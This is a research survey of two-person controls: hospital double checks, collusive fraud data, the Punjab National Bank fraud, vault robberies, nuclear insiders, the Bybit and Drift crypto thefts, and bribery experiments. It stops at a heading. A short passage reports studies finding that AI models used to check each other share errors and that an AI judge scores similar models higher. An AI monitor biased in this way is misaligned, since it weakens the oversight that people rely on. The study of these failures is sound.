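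Some evidence from hospital wards also favours double checks. Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, studied prescriptions in two units in Rio de Janeiro. Nurses had missed doses on 11 of the 260 prescriptions with a recorded double check (4%) and on 27 of the 192 without one (14%). However, a busy shift could cause both missed doses and missed checks, so the double check may not explain the difference.

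Simulations probably overstate how well second checkers perform. The 2026 trial had more than one planted error for every two doses, and nurses who know they are being tested have good reason to stay alert. The nurses overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward (Westbrook, 2026, *Outdated, overused and ineffective*).

Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when they need a second opinion. Her article describes an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, researchers saw no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. ISMP would keep independent checks but reserve them for a few especially dangerous tasks, so that nurses have time to do them properly. It also prefers barcode scanning for confirming the patient and the drug.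 Both Westbrook and ISMP would have nurses do fewer checks and take the remaining ones more seriously.

Most of this research concerns honest mistakes, but hospitals also use double checks to stop staff stealing drugs. All 82 English policies required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, which are legally restricted drugs such as opioids. Unlike a careless nurse, a thief can choose what to tell the second nurse, whom to ask and when, and would presumably pick a trusting colleague on a busy shift.

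### AI models as second checkers

Organisations can also have one AI model check another's work, and the protection again depends on how often both make the same mistake. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved, and that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Newer models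 have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the figures may have changed. Buying the second model from a different company is still a weak guarantee of independence unless someone has measured how often the two fail on the same cases.

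## How often does collusion defeat internal controls against fraud?

Nobody has counted how often colluders defeat a two-person control. About half of the cases that fraud investigators report involve more than one person, but this share doesn't measure how often two-person controls fail, because many of the accomplices were not controllers and many of the victims had few controls to defeat.

### What fraud examiners report

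The largest set of figures comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that surveys examiners every two years. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on examiners' descriptions of 2,402 cases, from 143 countries, in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Lower quartile of losses | Median loss | Upper quartile of losses | Mean loss |
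|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $12,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 | $696,000 |
| Two | 18% | $35,000 | $125,000 | $580,000 | $1,490,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $65,000 | $324,000 | $1,600,000 | $2,798,000 |

A few very large frauds raise the means far above the medians, even though ACFE caps the most extreme losses before averaging. Multiplying each mean by the number of cases suggests that groups of three or more took about 58% of the money lost, pairs 18% and lone fraudsters 24%.

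The number of people involved is still a poor guide to the size of any one fraud. A quarter of lone fraudsters took at least $250,000, twice the median for pairs. A quarter of the larger groups took $65,000 or less, which is hardly more than a typical lone fraudster took.

Median losses also rose with the number of perpetrators in the previous edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), from $75,000 for one person to $135,000 for two and $329,000 for three or more. The medians for pairs and larger groups have barely changed since then. The ratio of the largest median to the smallest rose from 4.4 to 5.9, almost entirely because the median loss from lone frauds fell.

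The share of cases with more than one perpetrator is less stable. It fell from 54% to 49% between the two editions, which may only reflect who answered the survey. In 2026 the share ranged from 33% to 72% across regions and was lowest in North America and Western Europe, so a change in the mix of countries would change the overall share.

The accounting firm KPMG collects separate figures from its own investigators, who work on cases at the victims' request. In KPMG's *Global profiles of the fraudster* (2025), 146 of 265 fraudsters (55%) had colluded. The figure was 62% in KPMG's *The Global Profiles of the Fraudster* (2016) and 70% in an earlier edition, according to IT-Online. KPMG suggests that technology may have made it easier to act alone. According to Business Standard, 34% of colluders in the 2016 study cost their employer at least $1 million, compared with 16% of lone fraudsters.

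KPMG found larger colluding groups than ACFE did. Pairs make up 37% of ACFE's collusive cases, but only 12 of KPMG's 146 colluders (8%) had a single partner. Another 103 had two to five partners, and 31 had more than five. KPMG's groups may be larger because companies hire an outside firm mainly for complicated cases, or because some investigators counted the main fraudster as a member of the group. The difference matters when deciding whether to require three approvals instead of two, because a third approver is a new obstacle to a pair, but a group of five may already include someone who can give the third approval.

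### How many of these frauds defeated a control?

Two controllers can collude only if at least two insiders take part in the fraud. When ACFE asked who else took part in the collusive cases, 48% of the answers were other employees, 29% vendors and 11% customers. If each case had one answer, about 24% of all frauds involved a second employee. KPMG's figure is higher, with 46% of all the fraudsters in its study colluding with other insiders. Of these, 57 worked only with insiders and 65 worked with outsiders as well.

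Between a quarter and a half of these frauds therefore involved a second insider. This is an upper limit on collusion between controllers, because the second insider might be someone whose approval no rule required, such as a driver or a salesperson.

Collusion with a vendor often doesn't involve the second controller. Suppose a purchasing manager takes bribes from a supplier, who recovers the money by charging 10% too much. An honest clerk approves the invoice because the goods arrived and the price matches the order. Both surveys would count this as collusion, even though the clerk took no part in it.

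Many victims also had few or no controls for colluders to defeat. In KPMG's 2025 study, investigators blamed weak controls for 76% of the frauds, and 51% of the victims had no anti-fraud controls. ACFE attributes more than half of its cases to missing controls or to someone overriding existing ones.

KPMG's 2016 study comes closest to measuring how often collusion defeats internal controls. Among fraudsters who colluded, 16% got around strong controls and another 20% disregarded the controls. Since 62% of the fraudsters colluded, collusion defeated strong controls in about 10% of all cases. This figure depends on investigators' opinions, and a control may look weaker to them after it has failed. The figure also doesn't show how many of the strong controls required a second person.

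### Why do collusive frauds cost more?

ACFE suggests that collusive frauds are larger partly because accomplices can get past controls such as separation of duties. This is plausible, since a clerk who needs a colleague's approval for payments over $10,000 would have to keep each theft at or below that amount when stealing alone.

But the size of a fraud can also determine how many people it needs. Stealing a lorryload of copper takes someone to release it, someone to drive it and someone to buy it, whether or not the company requires two signatures.

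Rank could also explain why losses are larger when there is collusion. The median loss was $475,000 when the main perpetrator was an owner or executive and about $50,000 when it was an ordinary employee. If senior people are also more likely to have accomplices, frauds involving collusion would show larger losses even if the accomplices made no difference. *Thieves from within* (Peltier-Rivest and Lanoue, 2012) tested this with data from ACFE's 2006 survey in Canada. Rank, collusion, gender and education each seemed to affect losses when considered separately, but only rank and collusion remained statistically significant when all four were considered together.

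The 2026 averages also suggest that rank does not fully explain the higher losses from collusion. Frauds by owners and executives cost $4.2 million on average, and frauds by managers $1.2 million. Assume that losses depended only on rank, that all 333 frauds by owners and executives involved at least three people, and that managers led the other 298 frauds by groups of that size. The average loss for these groups would then be $2.77 million, slightly below the $2.80 million that ACFE found. Some executives must have acted alone or in pairs, so rank probably explains much less than this.

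The median loss was $200,000 when employees colluded with other employees, $240,000 with vendors and $372,000 with customers. These figures fit ACFE's explanation less well, because if accomplices mainly helped by defeating internal approvals, collusion between employees should cause the largest losses. Outsiders may help in other ways, such as supplying false invoices or buying stolen goods.

All of these comparisons are less certain because ACFE asks each examiner to describe only the largest fraud they investigated in the period. If collusive frauds tend to be larger, the survey overrepresents them. Suppose every examiner investigated five frauds, one of them collusive, and the collusive one was the largest half of the time. Half of the cases in the survey would then be collusive, although the true share is a fifth.

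Undetected frauds could bias the figures in either direction. Colluders may stay hidden for longer because the people who would normally notice the fraud are part of it, and an examiner who overlooks an accomplice will record a lone fraudster. But any accomplice might also talk, and 43% of the frauds in the 2026 survey were detected through a tip.

Better data could distinguish between these explanations. If accomplices increase losses by defeating two-person controls, the gap in losses between lone and collusive frauds should be wide in organisations that require two approvals and narrow in those that require one. If large frauds simply need more people, the gap should be similar in both. ACFE already asks which controls each victim had, but the 18 controls listed in its regional tables do not include dual approval or separation of duties.

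Investigators would also need to record whether the accomplice was the person whose approval the rule required, and how long the fraud lasted. A typical fraud in the 2026 survey ran for 12 months before detection. Comparing losses per month would show whether groups steal faster or just avoid detection for longer. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need to know how many attempts the controls had stopped, which a survey of successful frauds does not count.

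### How accomplices come together

Research on fraud has mostly focused on individuals. *The Ties that Bind* (Free and Murphy, 2015) criticised this approach and drew on interviews with 37 people convicted of frauds such as insider trading, money laundering and falsifying accounts to learn why they had offended with others. In a talk summarised in UNSW Business School's *Why do people commit fraud?* (2015), Free argued that collusion is more common than people think and that most recent major frauds involved extensive collaboration. The interviewees had all been caught, so their accounts may not describe groups that escape detection.

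In KPMG's 2025 study, 50 of 134 relationships between employees and their outside partners rested on shared financial interests. Another 63 were personal or professional: 24 pairs had worked together before, 18 were friends, 16 were relatives and 5 were romantic partners. Investigators classified only five as "engineered" social relationships, which presumably means that one person had befriended the other to commit the fraud.

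The relationships also tended to be long. In KPMG's chart, the "duration of collusion before fraud" was at least a year in 56 of the 60 cases where it was known. The label probably refers to how long the partners had been connected, so most of these accomplices seem to have had time to judge each other before they stole anything.

This pattern is a problem for the independence assumption. Two old friends paired as controllers may find it unusually easy to discuss a fraud. Rotating staff can break up such pairs, but it doesn't address a buyer's friendship with a supplier unless the organisation also changes who deals with that supplier. ACFE's examiners noticed an unusually close relationship with a vendor or customer in 17% of all cases and 29% of corruption cases.

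Colluders' friendships and messages may also be easier to find than traces of collusion in the accounts. KPMG's investigators found evidence of collusion in emails in 89 of the 146 cases, through interviews in 81, and in financial records in 67. According to the auditing standards, colluders can make the records agree with each other.

### Two people and one password at Punjab National Bank

A fraud that Punjab National Bank uncovered in 2018 shows how hard it can be to tell whether collusion defeated a control. The bank, which the Indian government mostly owns, issued *letters of undertaking*. These are guarantees that allow an importer to borrow from a foreign bank. Westminster Magistrates' Court's *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (2022), a judgment on the extradition of an Indian diamond merchant from Britain, describes the procedure:

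1. The importer applies to a branch and supplies documents about the purchase.
2. The head of the branch approves the letter if the importer has a large enough credit limit. Otherwise, the importer must deposit 110% of the amount in cash.
3. Staff in the foreign exchange department send the guarantee to the foreign bank through SWIFT, a messaging network for banks.
4. They also enter the letter in the bank's core banking system, so that the bank can keep track of what it might owe, and charge the importer a commission.
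5. If the importer does not repay the foreign bank on time, Punjab National Bank has to pay.

Indian prosecutors accuse Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager at a Mumbai branch, and Manoj Kharat, a more junior employee, of issuing letters to Modi's firms without the required approval, deposits or entries in the core system. *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (Court of Special Judge (C.B.I.) for Greater Mumbai, 2025) summarises the prosecution's case that bank officials issued 1,214 such letters, worth about $3.73 billion, between 2011 and 2017. The firms used new letters to repay the loans from old ones. When the scheme ended, 150 letters worth about $1 billion were unpaid.

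These are still allegations. Modi's lawyers argued that senior bankers knew about the arrangement and that it was ordinary lending. The judge in London rejected this, but only had to decide whether there was a case to answer. Shetty has admitted issuing letters but denies making money from them, according to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). In March 2026 two British judges refused to reopen Modi's appeal against extradition, according to 3 Raymond Buildings' *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026). Two barristers from those chambers represented India.

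Defeating the two-person control in the Punjab National Bank fraud may not have required two employees to collude. SWIFT had one role for sending a message and another for reviewing it. But according to the court documents and bank executives cited in Firstpost's *Why Rs 11400 cr Punjab National Bank fraud went on unnoticed*, Shetty had passwords that let him do both, and so, at least sometimes, did a more junior official. The Tribune reported that Shetty told investigators he had illegally obtained a higher-level password and shared it with colleagues and with directors of Modi's company.

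If these reports are right, Shetty could both send and approve a guarantee on SWIFT by himself, though he may have had accomplices. A survey would count this as a collusive fraud and could not show that one person was already able to complete both steps of the two-person control.

The core banking system should have exposed the fraud even if two people had colluded over the SWIFT messages. The judge in London concluded that the only reasonable explanation for the missing entries was an attempt to mislead the bank. The bank also collected only 78 million rupees in commission on the 150 unpaid letters, when it should have charged about 2.4 billion.

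In August 2016, after a similar fraud at another bank, India's central bank had also advised banks to consider linking SWIFT to their core systems and requiring a third level of authorisation for large transactions. A central bank official later said that Punjab National Bank should have compared the two systems every day. A third authorisation might have failed as the second did if staff had shared that password too. A daily comparison by someone outside the branch would have revealed the missing entries however many people at the branch were involved.

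The scheme collapsed after Shetty retired in May 2017. When Modi's firms asked for new letters in January 2018, an official told them to deposit the full amount in cash. Staff then found eight earlier letters that were about to fall due and were missing from the core system. One employee told investigators that, a month earlier, her supervisor had mentioned a request from Modi to keep issuing letters without recording them, as Shetty had done. If her account is accurate, the fraud could not continue unless Shetty's successors joined it. Compulsory holidays or job rotation might have made it depend on other staff's cooperation years earlier.

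## How have two-person rules been beaten in vaults, nuclear forces and digital treasuries?

In the best-documented cases, outsiders beat a two-person control by threatening or deceiving the people they needed. Cases of two vetted insiders willingly working together to defeat one are much harder to find. In several scandals that look like examples, there was no two-person rule or nobody broke it.

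| Case | Two-person control | What linked the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Walker spy ring, 1967–1985 | No known breach; the rule for code material apparently came later | Family and friendship |
| Missile officers' test cheating, 2014 | Two officers needed for a launch; no known breach | Pressure to score well |
| Attempted uranium theft in Russia, 1998 | Unknown | A plot among staff |
| Brink's-Mat robbery, 1983 | Two employees needed to open the vault | One gang threatened both |
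| Northern Bank robbery, 2004 | Two managers needed to open the vault | One gang held relatives of both |
| Bybit theft, 2025 | Several signers needed for a transfer | All saw the same false display |
| Drift theft, 2026 | Any two of five signers | Probably the same false trading partner |

### Vetted insiders acting together

John Walker, a communications specialist in the U.S. Navy, had debts from a failing restaurant when he walked into the Soviet embassy in 1967 and offered to sell code material. According to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022), he brought in Jerry Whitworth, a friend and fellow Navy communications specialist, in 1973. Walker's brother Arthur and son Michael also joined, and the ring spied for more than 17 years before the FBI arrested all four men in 1985. USNI News' *John Walker Spy Ring* (2014) quotes the Secretary of Defense's conclusion that the ring gave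 Moscow access to weapons data, naval tactics and details of training and readiness.

The ring had four members, but it does not seem to have defeated a two-person rule. Walker spied for about six years before he recruited Whitworth, which suggests that one person could copy the code material alone. In a comment on a blog post by the security expert Schneier (2005), a veteran recalled that two-person control of this material began after Walker's arrest. The veteran said everyone then belonged to one of two groups, and called the result "a scheduling nightmare". One person's memory is weak evidence, but it fits Walker's years of working alone.

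Walker retired from the Navy in 1976, so the ring then needed Whitworth for his access. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* names the two men as the ring's key members. They could supply material one after the other, whereas a two-person rule would have required two people to cooperate on the same occasion. Walker would have had to win over whichever colleague was on duty with him, whereas the three people he recruited were his brother, his son and a friend.

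The missile officers' scandal involved many more people. Launching an American land-based missile takes at least two officers, as it did with the Titan II. In January 2014 the U.S. Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test, and that others had known and kept quiet. The Air Force first suspended 34 officers, but the number later passed 90, about half of the base's launch crews.

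The officers colluded to cheat on a test, and the Air Force reported no breach of the two-person rule. The scandal is still relevant to the independence assumption because the rule relies on officers to report each other's violations, and dozens who had passed the screening for nuclear duties chose not to report their colleagues. They might have acted very differently if a partner had tried to launch a missile, so their silence about a test is limited evidence about the rule.

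Guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, cheated in a similar way. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes what the Department of Energy's inspector general found there in 2004. For years, managers at Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, had told them in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The managers also swapped in the best-prepared guards. Several participants said that the defenders had disabled the sensors in their laser equipment, so the system never counted them as shot. Wackenhut's guard force scored "outstanding" and earned $2.2 million in bonuses. Again, nobody broke a two-person rule. But the case shows a problem with Bunn's earlier suggestion to measure guard forces through mock attacks, since the guards and their managers may both gain from a false result.

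Groups of insiders have also tried to steal nuclear material. In 1998, conspirators at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to take 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Russia's security service said it had foiled the plot. Bunn and Sagan do not say how many people took part or whether the facility had a two-person rule, so the case is evidence that insiders conspire, but not that they can beat such a rule. One person committed one of the first well-documented thefts. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee, took 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow.

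Nuclear security experts tend to discount the threat from groups of insiders. In a survey covering most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, most experts considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Bunn and Sagan think this is a mistake, citing a RAND study of insider crime in other industries in which conspiracies among insiders made up about 10% of cases.

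In the same study, 92% of those who conspired with other insiders wanted money, compared with 68% of those who acted alone, according to *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019). Most of the other lone insiders acted out of emotional disturbance, including anger at their employer. The difference may arise because two people can easily split money, while a private grievance gives a colleague little reason to join in.

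Some grievances are shared, however. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, both Sikhs, conspired to assassinate her a few months after she ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. One had served her for years and was her favourite, while the other was new to the team. No formal two-person rule applied, but each guard's job included stopping an attack by the other. The crackdown gave both of them a motive at the same time.

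Screening can also link two people's failures. Both members of a nuclear team pass the same checks, so the checks may miss the same problem in both. Schouten cites a 1991 study of a submarine base in Washington State, where just over 1,000 people were certified for nuclear duties. In one year, certified staff there were responsible for two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide.

### Threatening both keyholders

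The security company Brink's-Mat kept gold in a depot near Heathrow Airport in London and divided the vault's keys and combinations so that no employee could open it alone. *The Perfect Heist* (Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues, 2015) describes how robbers got around this on 26 November 1983. Six armed men entered soon after the depot opened and tied up the employees. They called by name the two who held the keys and combinations, poured petrol over them and threatened to set them alight.

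The two men opened the outer door. The company had recently changed the combinations to the inner doors, and the man who was supposed to know them was too frightened to remember, so the inner vaults stayed shut. But 76 boxes of gold were waiting for shipment in the outer chamber. The robbers left with about £26 million in bullion, at least eight times what the inner vaults held.

An employee had told the robbers how the depot worked, and he was monitoring the security cameras during the robbery. This willing insider could not have opened the vault alone, but he could tell the gang which two people to threaten. The depot's security supervisor recalled that the robbers "told me how to get into my own vault".

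The robbers of the Northern Bank in Belfast took hostages to coerce the two managers who had to work together to open the vault. At 10 p.m. on Sunday 19 December 2004, masked men arrived at the home of one manager, Chris Ward. Some stayed to guard his parents, brother and girlfriend, and another took Ward to the house of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan. Men posing as police officers had already tied up McMullan and his wife, and the gang later moved her to an unknown location. The robbers told the two managers what to do at work the next day and said their families would die if they failed.

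The robbers left the house at 6:30 on Monday morning. Ward and McMullan went to work as usual and spent the day among colleagues they could have told. At 6 p.m., when everyone else had gone home, they let the gang into the bank. Bunn and Sagan put the loss at £26 million, while newspaper headlines they cite give £26.5 million. Prosecutors later charged Ward with helping the robbers willingly. The judge remarked to McMullan that the robbers had not needed dynamite, and McMullan replied, "You just need to take someone's wife away from them." The court acquitted Ward.

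Both robberies fit a wider pattern. In ten of the 23 large heists and attempted heists that Lafleur and colleagues studied, thieves threatened guards or employees who held keys or combinations. Lafleur and colleagues identified 27 insiders, 11 of whom acted under threat. Thieves had recruited only three, probably because a person who refuses may go to the police. Only one heist, at a safe deposit centre in London in 1987, had more than one willing insider, and those two were the owner and a customer. None of the 23 heists is therefore a clear example of two willing controllers defeating a two-person rule.

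A gang can also threaten one person and use them to deceive another. In 2006 a gang kidnapped the manager of a Securitas cash depot in Kent, along with his wife and child. The manager then persuaded the control-room guard to admit him and a robber dressed as a police officer, who overpowered the guard and let in the others. The guard trusted the manager because he knew him, and saw no sign that he was acting under threat.

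Threats are less effective if someone outside the robbers' reach can notice that something is wrong. During a robbery at a Chase Manhattan branch in New York in 1972, a colleague from headquarters happened to telephone the branch manager. The manager hinted that there was a problem, and the colleague called the police. At Northern Bank, two managers under threat had a whole working day to give a similar hint, but the robbers were holding their relatives somewhere else, so raising the alarm might have saved the money but got someone killed.

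Lafleur and colleagues want designers to find ways for threatened staff to hinder a robbery without endangering themselves, which is difficult. A sign in the Securitas guards' booth read "Don't Be a Hero". This was sensible advice for the guards, but any robber who knew about it could infer that they would surrender at the sight of a weapon.

### Does splitting control make coercion easier?

In *The Other Insiders*, Applegate (2014) proposed that two-person control might protect against dishonest insiders while making honest ones easier to coerce. Applegate was an Air Force cadet working at Sandia National Laboratories, the American nuclear weapons laboratory that also produced the heist study. Applegate reasoned that someone who holds half of a code may feel less responsible for protecting it, because that half opens nothing alone, and expected the effect to grow as more people shared control.

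The slides propose a survey to test this. Participants would imagine protecting something valuable, such as an asset worth $50 million, alone, with one other person or as one of five. They would consider threats ranging from an injury to the deaths of their family. The slides contain no results, and they give the Northern Bank loss as £1.2 million, about a twentieth of the real figure.

For splitting control to help robbers overall, it would have to weaken each person's resistance considerably. Suppose a lone keyholder gives in to a threat with probability 0.5. If two people must both give in, and they decide independently, splitting makes the robbery more likely to succeed only if each gives in with probability above about 0.71, because

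0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5.

With five keyholders, each would have to give in with probability above 0.87. A smaller effect could still do harm if the decisions are linked. If the others always give in once the first does, even a slight loss of resistance in the first makes the split arrangement weaker than a single keyholder.

Applegate's effect seems more plausible for milder threats, which people have some real choice about resisting. When a family member's life is at stake, a lone keyholder would probably give in almost every time, so sharing responsibility could hardly make matters worse. Splitting control also makes a robbery harder to organise. The Northern Bank gang had to control two households overnight, and an escape from either could have ruined the plan.

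### Deceiving several signers

Thieves have taken far larger sums in cryptocurrency without threatening anyone. Anyone who has the secret key to an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it, and usually no bank can reverse the payment. Many companies therefore use a *multi-signature wallet*, where software enforces a threshold rule by releasing funds only after a set number of key holders have signed the same transaction.

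The software can verify that enough people have signed, but not that they understood what they signed. Few people can read raw transaction data, so signers rely on a screen that describes the transaction in ordinary language. If they all see the same false description, each can check it carefully and still approve a theft.

In February 2025, thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by deceiving the people who signed its transactions. Investigators working for Bybit found that the thieves had tampered with the web page, supplied by another company, that the signers used to view transactions. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but their approval gave the thieves control of one of those wallets. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026) puts the loss at $1.5 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. More signers would have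 added little protection if they had all relied on the same page.

The theft from Drift Protocol in April 2026 combined technical deception with months of personal contact. Drift is an exchange on a blockchain called Solana. A Security Council of five people controlled its most important settings, and any two of them could approve a change. Drift (2026) published an account of the contacts that month, and TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In USD 285 Million Heist* (2026) reconstructed the theft from blockchain records and other evidence. Together they give this sequence:

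1. In autumn 2025, people posing as a trading firm approached members of Drift's team at a large industry conference.
2. Over the winter they discussed trading strategies with the team, joined working sessions and deposited more than $1 million of their own money on the exchange.
3. In February and March 2026 they met team members again at conferences. They also shared links to software that they claimed to be developing, as real trading firms often do.
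4. Between 23 and 30 March, the thieves prepared transactions that looked routine but contained hidden permissions, and obtained council members' signatures on them in advance.
5. On 27 March, Drift moved to a new 2-of-5 arrangement with no delay between the approval of a change and its execution.
6. On 1 April, the thieves used the signed transactions to take control. They raised the withdrawal limits, used a nearly worthless token as security and emptied the exchange in about 12 minutes.

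Drift put the loss at $280 million (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana*), while TRM Labs estimated $285 million. The $1 million deposit that helped win the team's trust was less than 1% of either figure.

It is still unclear exactly how the thieves obtained the signatures. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, says that the thieves tricked two council members into signing. Drift's first statement, quoted in The Record's *Drift crypto platform confirms $280 million stolen in hack*, was less definite and referred to "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals". An unauthorised approval might mean that malicious software signed without the owner's knowledge. Drift later said, in findings it called preliminary, that two team members might have been compromised, one through shared code and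 the other through a test version of an app.

The false trading firm is the most likely link between the two signers. The Record reports that the firm's members wiped their chat with Drift after the theft began. In April, Drift linked the theft with moderate to high confidence to UNC4736, a North Korean group, and said that the people at the conferences were not North Koreans. In June, Drift (2026) announced that the security company Mandiant had conclusively attributed the attack to a different North Korean group, UNC6862, but did not explain how the thieves had deceived the signers.

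Signing in advance made the control weaker than its 2-of-5 threshold indicates. According to Crowell & Moring, an ordinary Solana transaction expires after about 90 seconds, so both signers would have to make their mistakes at nearly the same time. The thieves used a legitimate feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, so they could deceive one signer and then deceive the other on a different day. A Titan II crew, by contrast, had to turn its two keys together.

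Commentators blamed the low threshold and the missing delay. Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) compares Drift with Resolv, another cryptocurrency project that thieves had attacked ten days earlier. Resolv had no multi-signature control, while Drift had one with a low threshold and no further safeguards. Crowell & Moring recommends requiring a majority of signers, such as three of five, and waiting 24 to 72 hours before carrying out a major change.

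How much a higher threshold helps depends on what the signers have in common. Suppose the false trading firm had a 50% chance of deceiving each of the five council members, independently of the others. It would get at least two signatures 81% of the time, at least three 50% of the time and at least four 19% of the time. A higher threshold would not help against a single false display that all the signers rely on, like the one at Bybit.

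A delay can help even when every signer has made the same mistake, because it gives other people time to notice. At Drift, the remaining council members or an outside firm watching the blockchain might have seen that someone was about to take over the exchange. But a 72-hour delay only postpones the theft unless someone is watching, understands the change and has the power to stop it.

### Common weaknesses and missing cases

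In the Brink's-Mat, Northern Bank, Bybit and Drift thefts, one adversary reached every controller it needed, without needing the controllers to trust or even talk to each other. Neither loyalty nor hostility between the two managers at Northern Bank would have protected the vault. Rotating staff makes the right people harder to identify, but an adversary with inside information or access to shared software can still find them.

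Some organisations also weaken their own controls before anyone attacks. Drift had no delay in place when the thieves struck. At the Antwerp Diamond Center, staff were supposed to store the two parts of the vault key separately, but they kept both in a lockbox near the vault. In 2003, thieves took the key and used it in a theft of at least $108 million.

We can't tell from these cases how often two-person controls fail. Lafleur and colleagues chose heists that were mostly famous for their size or ingenuity, and only five of the 23 failed. A gang that studies a vault, learns that it needs two keyholders and gives up rarely appears in any record. If ten gangs succeed, 20 or 2,000 may have considered trying, and the control looks equally weak to anyone who knows only about the ten. The problem is worse for nuclear sites because, as Lafleur told R&D World, attacks on nuclear materials are so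 rare that there is very little history to learn from.

The record is probably also biased towards some methods. Freed hostages describe what happened, and anyone can see a large cryptocurrency theft on a public blockchain. Two insiders who quietly steal together have good reason to hide it. Bunn and Sagan note that, in some nuclear thefts, nobody knew the material was missing until it turned up elsewhere. The shortage of confirmed cases of willing collusion may therefore mean that it is rare, hard to detect, or both.

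## Are two people harder to bribe than one?

Economists can see every offer in a laboratory experiment on bribery, including the ones people refuse, which they cannot do in real cases. The results do not support the common belief that two people are always harder to bribe than one. In several experiments, people who could discuss a bribe with a partner were more corrupt than people deciding alone, even though either partner could block the deal.

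### How a bribery game works

Most of these experiments build on a game that Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) introduced in *An Experimental Bribery Game*. One player can pay another, the "official", for a favour that harms other people. As in real corruption, no court will make the official keep the bargain. Abbink and colleagues found that bribery relationships formed anyway, and that the harm to others made no apparent difference.

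Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, used a version with points worth 5 euro cents each:

1. The briber starts with 12 points and offers the official any number of them. The experimenter triples the offer, because a bribe is usually worth more to a poorly paid official than to a rich firm.
2. The official accepts or rejects the money. An official who rejects it keeps only the original, untripled amount, and the rest goes to the public.
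3. An official who has accepted then decides whether to deliver the favour. Delivery gives the briber 16 points, costs the official 4 and costs the public 24. If the official keeps the bribe and does nothing, the public loses only 4.

The "public" was either four other people in the room or the charity Doctors without Borders, whose donation shrank with each corrupt deal. The instructions avoided words such as "bribe".

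Suppose the briber and the official each start with 12 points, the briber offers 5, and the official delivers. The briber ends with 12 − 5 + 16 = 23 points, and the official ends with 12 + 15 − 4 = 23. Each gains 11 points and the public loses 24. The official could have had 27 points by keeping the bribe and doing nothing, so a briber who expects officials to be purely selfish should offer nothing. In practice, bribers often paid and officials often delivered.

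### Pairs who talked themselves into it

Schikora compared single officials with pairs in an experiment with 192 people at the University of Munich. Each briber faced the same official or pair for ten rounds. The members of a pair voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could chat online for one minute. If they didn't agree after that, the less corrupt choice stood, so an honest official could veto any deal.

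| Who decided | Average offer, in points | Corrupt deals completed |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 3.2 | 25% |
| A pair, each receiving the full bribe | 3.6 | 47% |
| A pair, splitting the bribe | 4.2 | 42% |

Schikora gave each member of some pairs the full bribe to separate the effect of splitting a bribe from the effect of deciding together. Splitting should make corruption less attractive, since each official gets half as much and the briber has to pay double to offer the same temptation. The completion rate was five points lower when pairs split the bribe, although the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.08). Bribers also made up for part of the loss by offering more. Deciding together increased corruption by much more than splitting the bribe seemed to reduce it.

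This result is surprising because either official could veto a deal. If two officials faced the same bribes and each chose as they would have alone, they could complete at most 25% of the deals, even if they always agreed. It is similarly surprising that the early-career nurses caught fewer errors in pairs. In both cases, having a partner seems to have changed how people behaved.

Pairs were not significantly more likely than single officials to accept the money, but they were more likely to deliver the favour afterwards. They also responded more to the size of the bribe. Schikora's model estimates that a single official completed 15% of deals when the offer was 2 points and 56% when it was 8. For a pair in which each received the full bribe, the estimates were 9% and 72%. Pairs apparently worked out that they would make more money over ten rounds by rewarding generous bribers and disappointing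 stingy ones.

Much of the extra corruption came from pairs who disagreed in the first vote but went on to deliver. When each member received the full bribe, both initially voted to deliver in 24% of cases, about the same as the rate for single officials. They disagreed in another 32%, and nearly three quarters of those disagreements ended with delivery. When they split the bribe, both initially voted to deliver in 22% of cases and disagreed in 39%, and just over half of the disagreements ended with delivery. If the first vote had been final, pairs would therefore have been about as corrupt as single officials. This comparison is rough, because conversations in earlier rounds may have influenced later first votes.

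Of the 28 pairs, 22 used the chat. Schikora sorted their messages into 132 statements, and in 56% of these an official argued for a strategy to make more money. One official wrote, "Let us cooperate, otherwise we won't get any profit in the next period(s)". Others wanted to withhold the favour once so that the briber would pay more next time. Officials mentioned the harm to others in only 12% of the statements. When someone did mention it, a reply about profit followed more than three quarters of the time, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

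### Does talking explain the difference?

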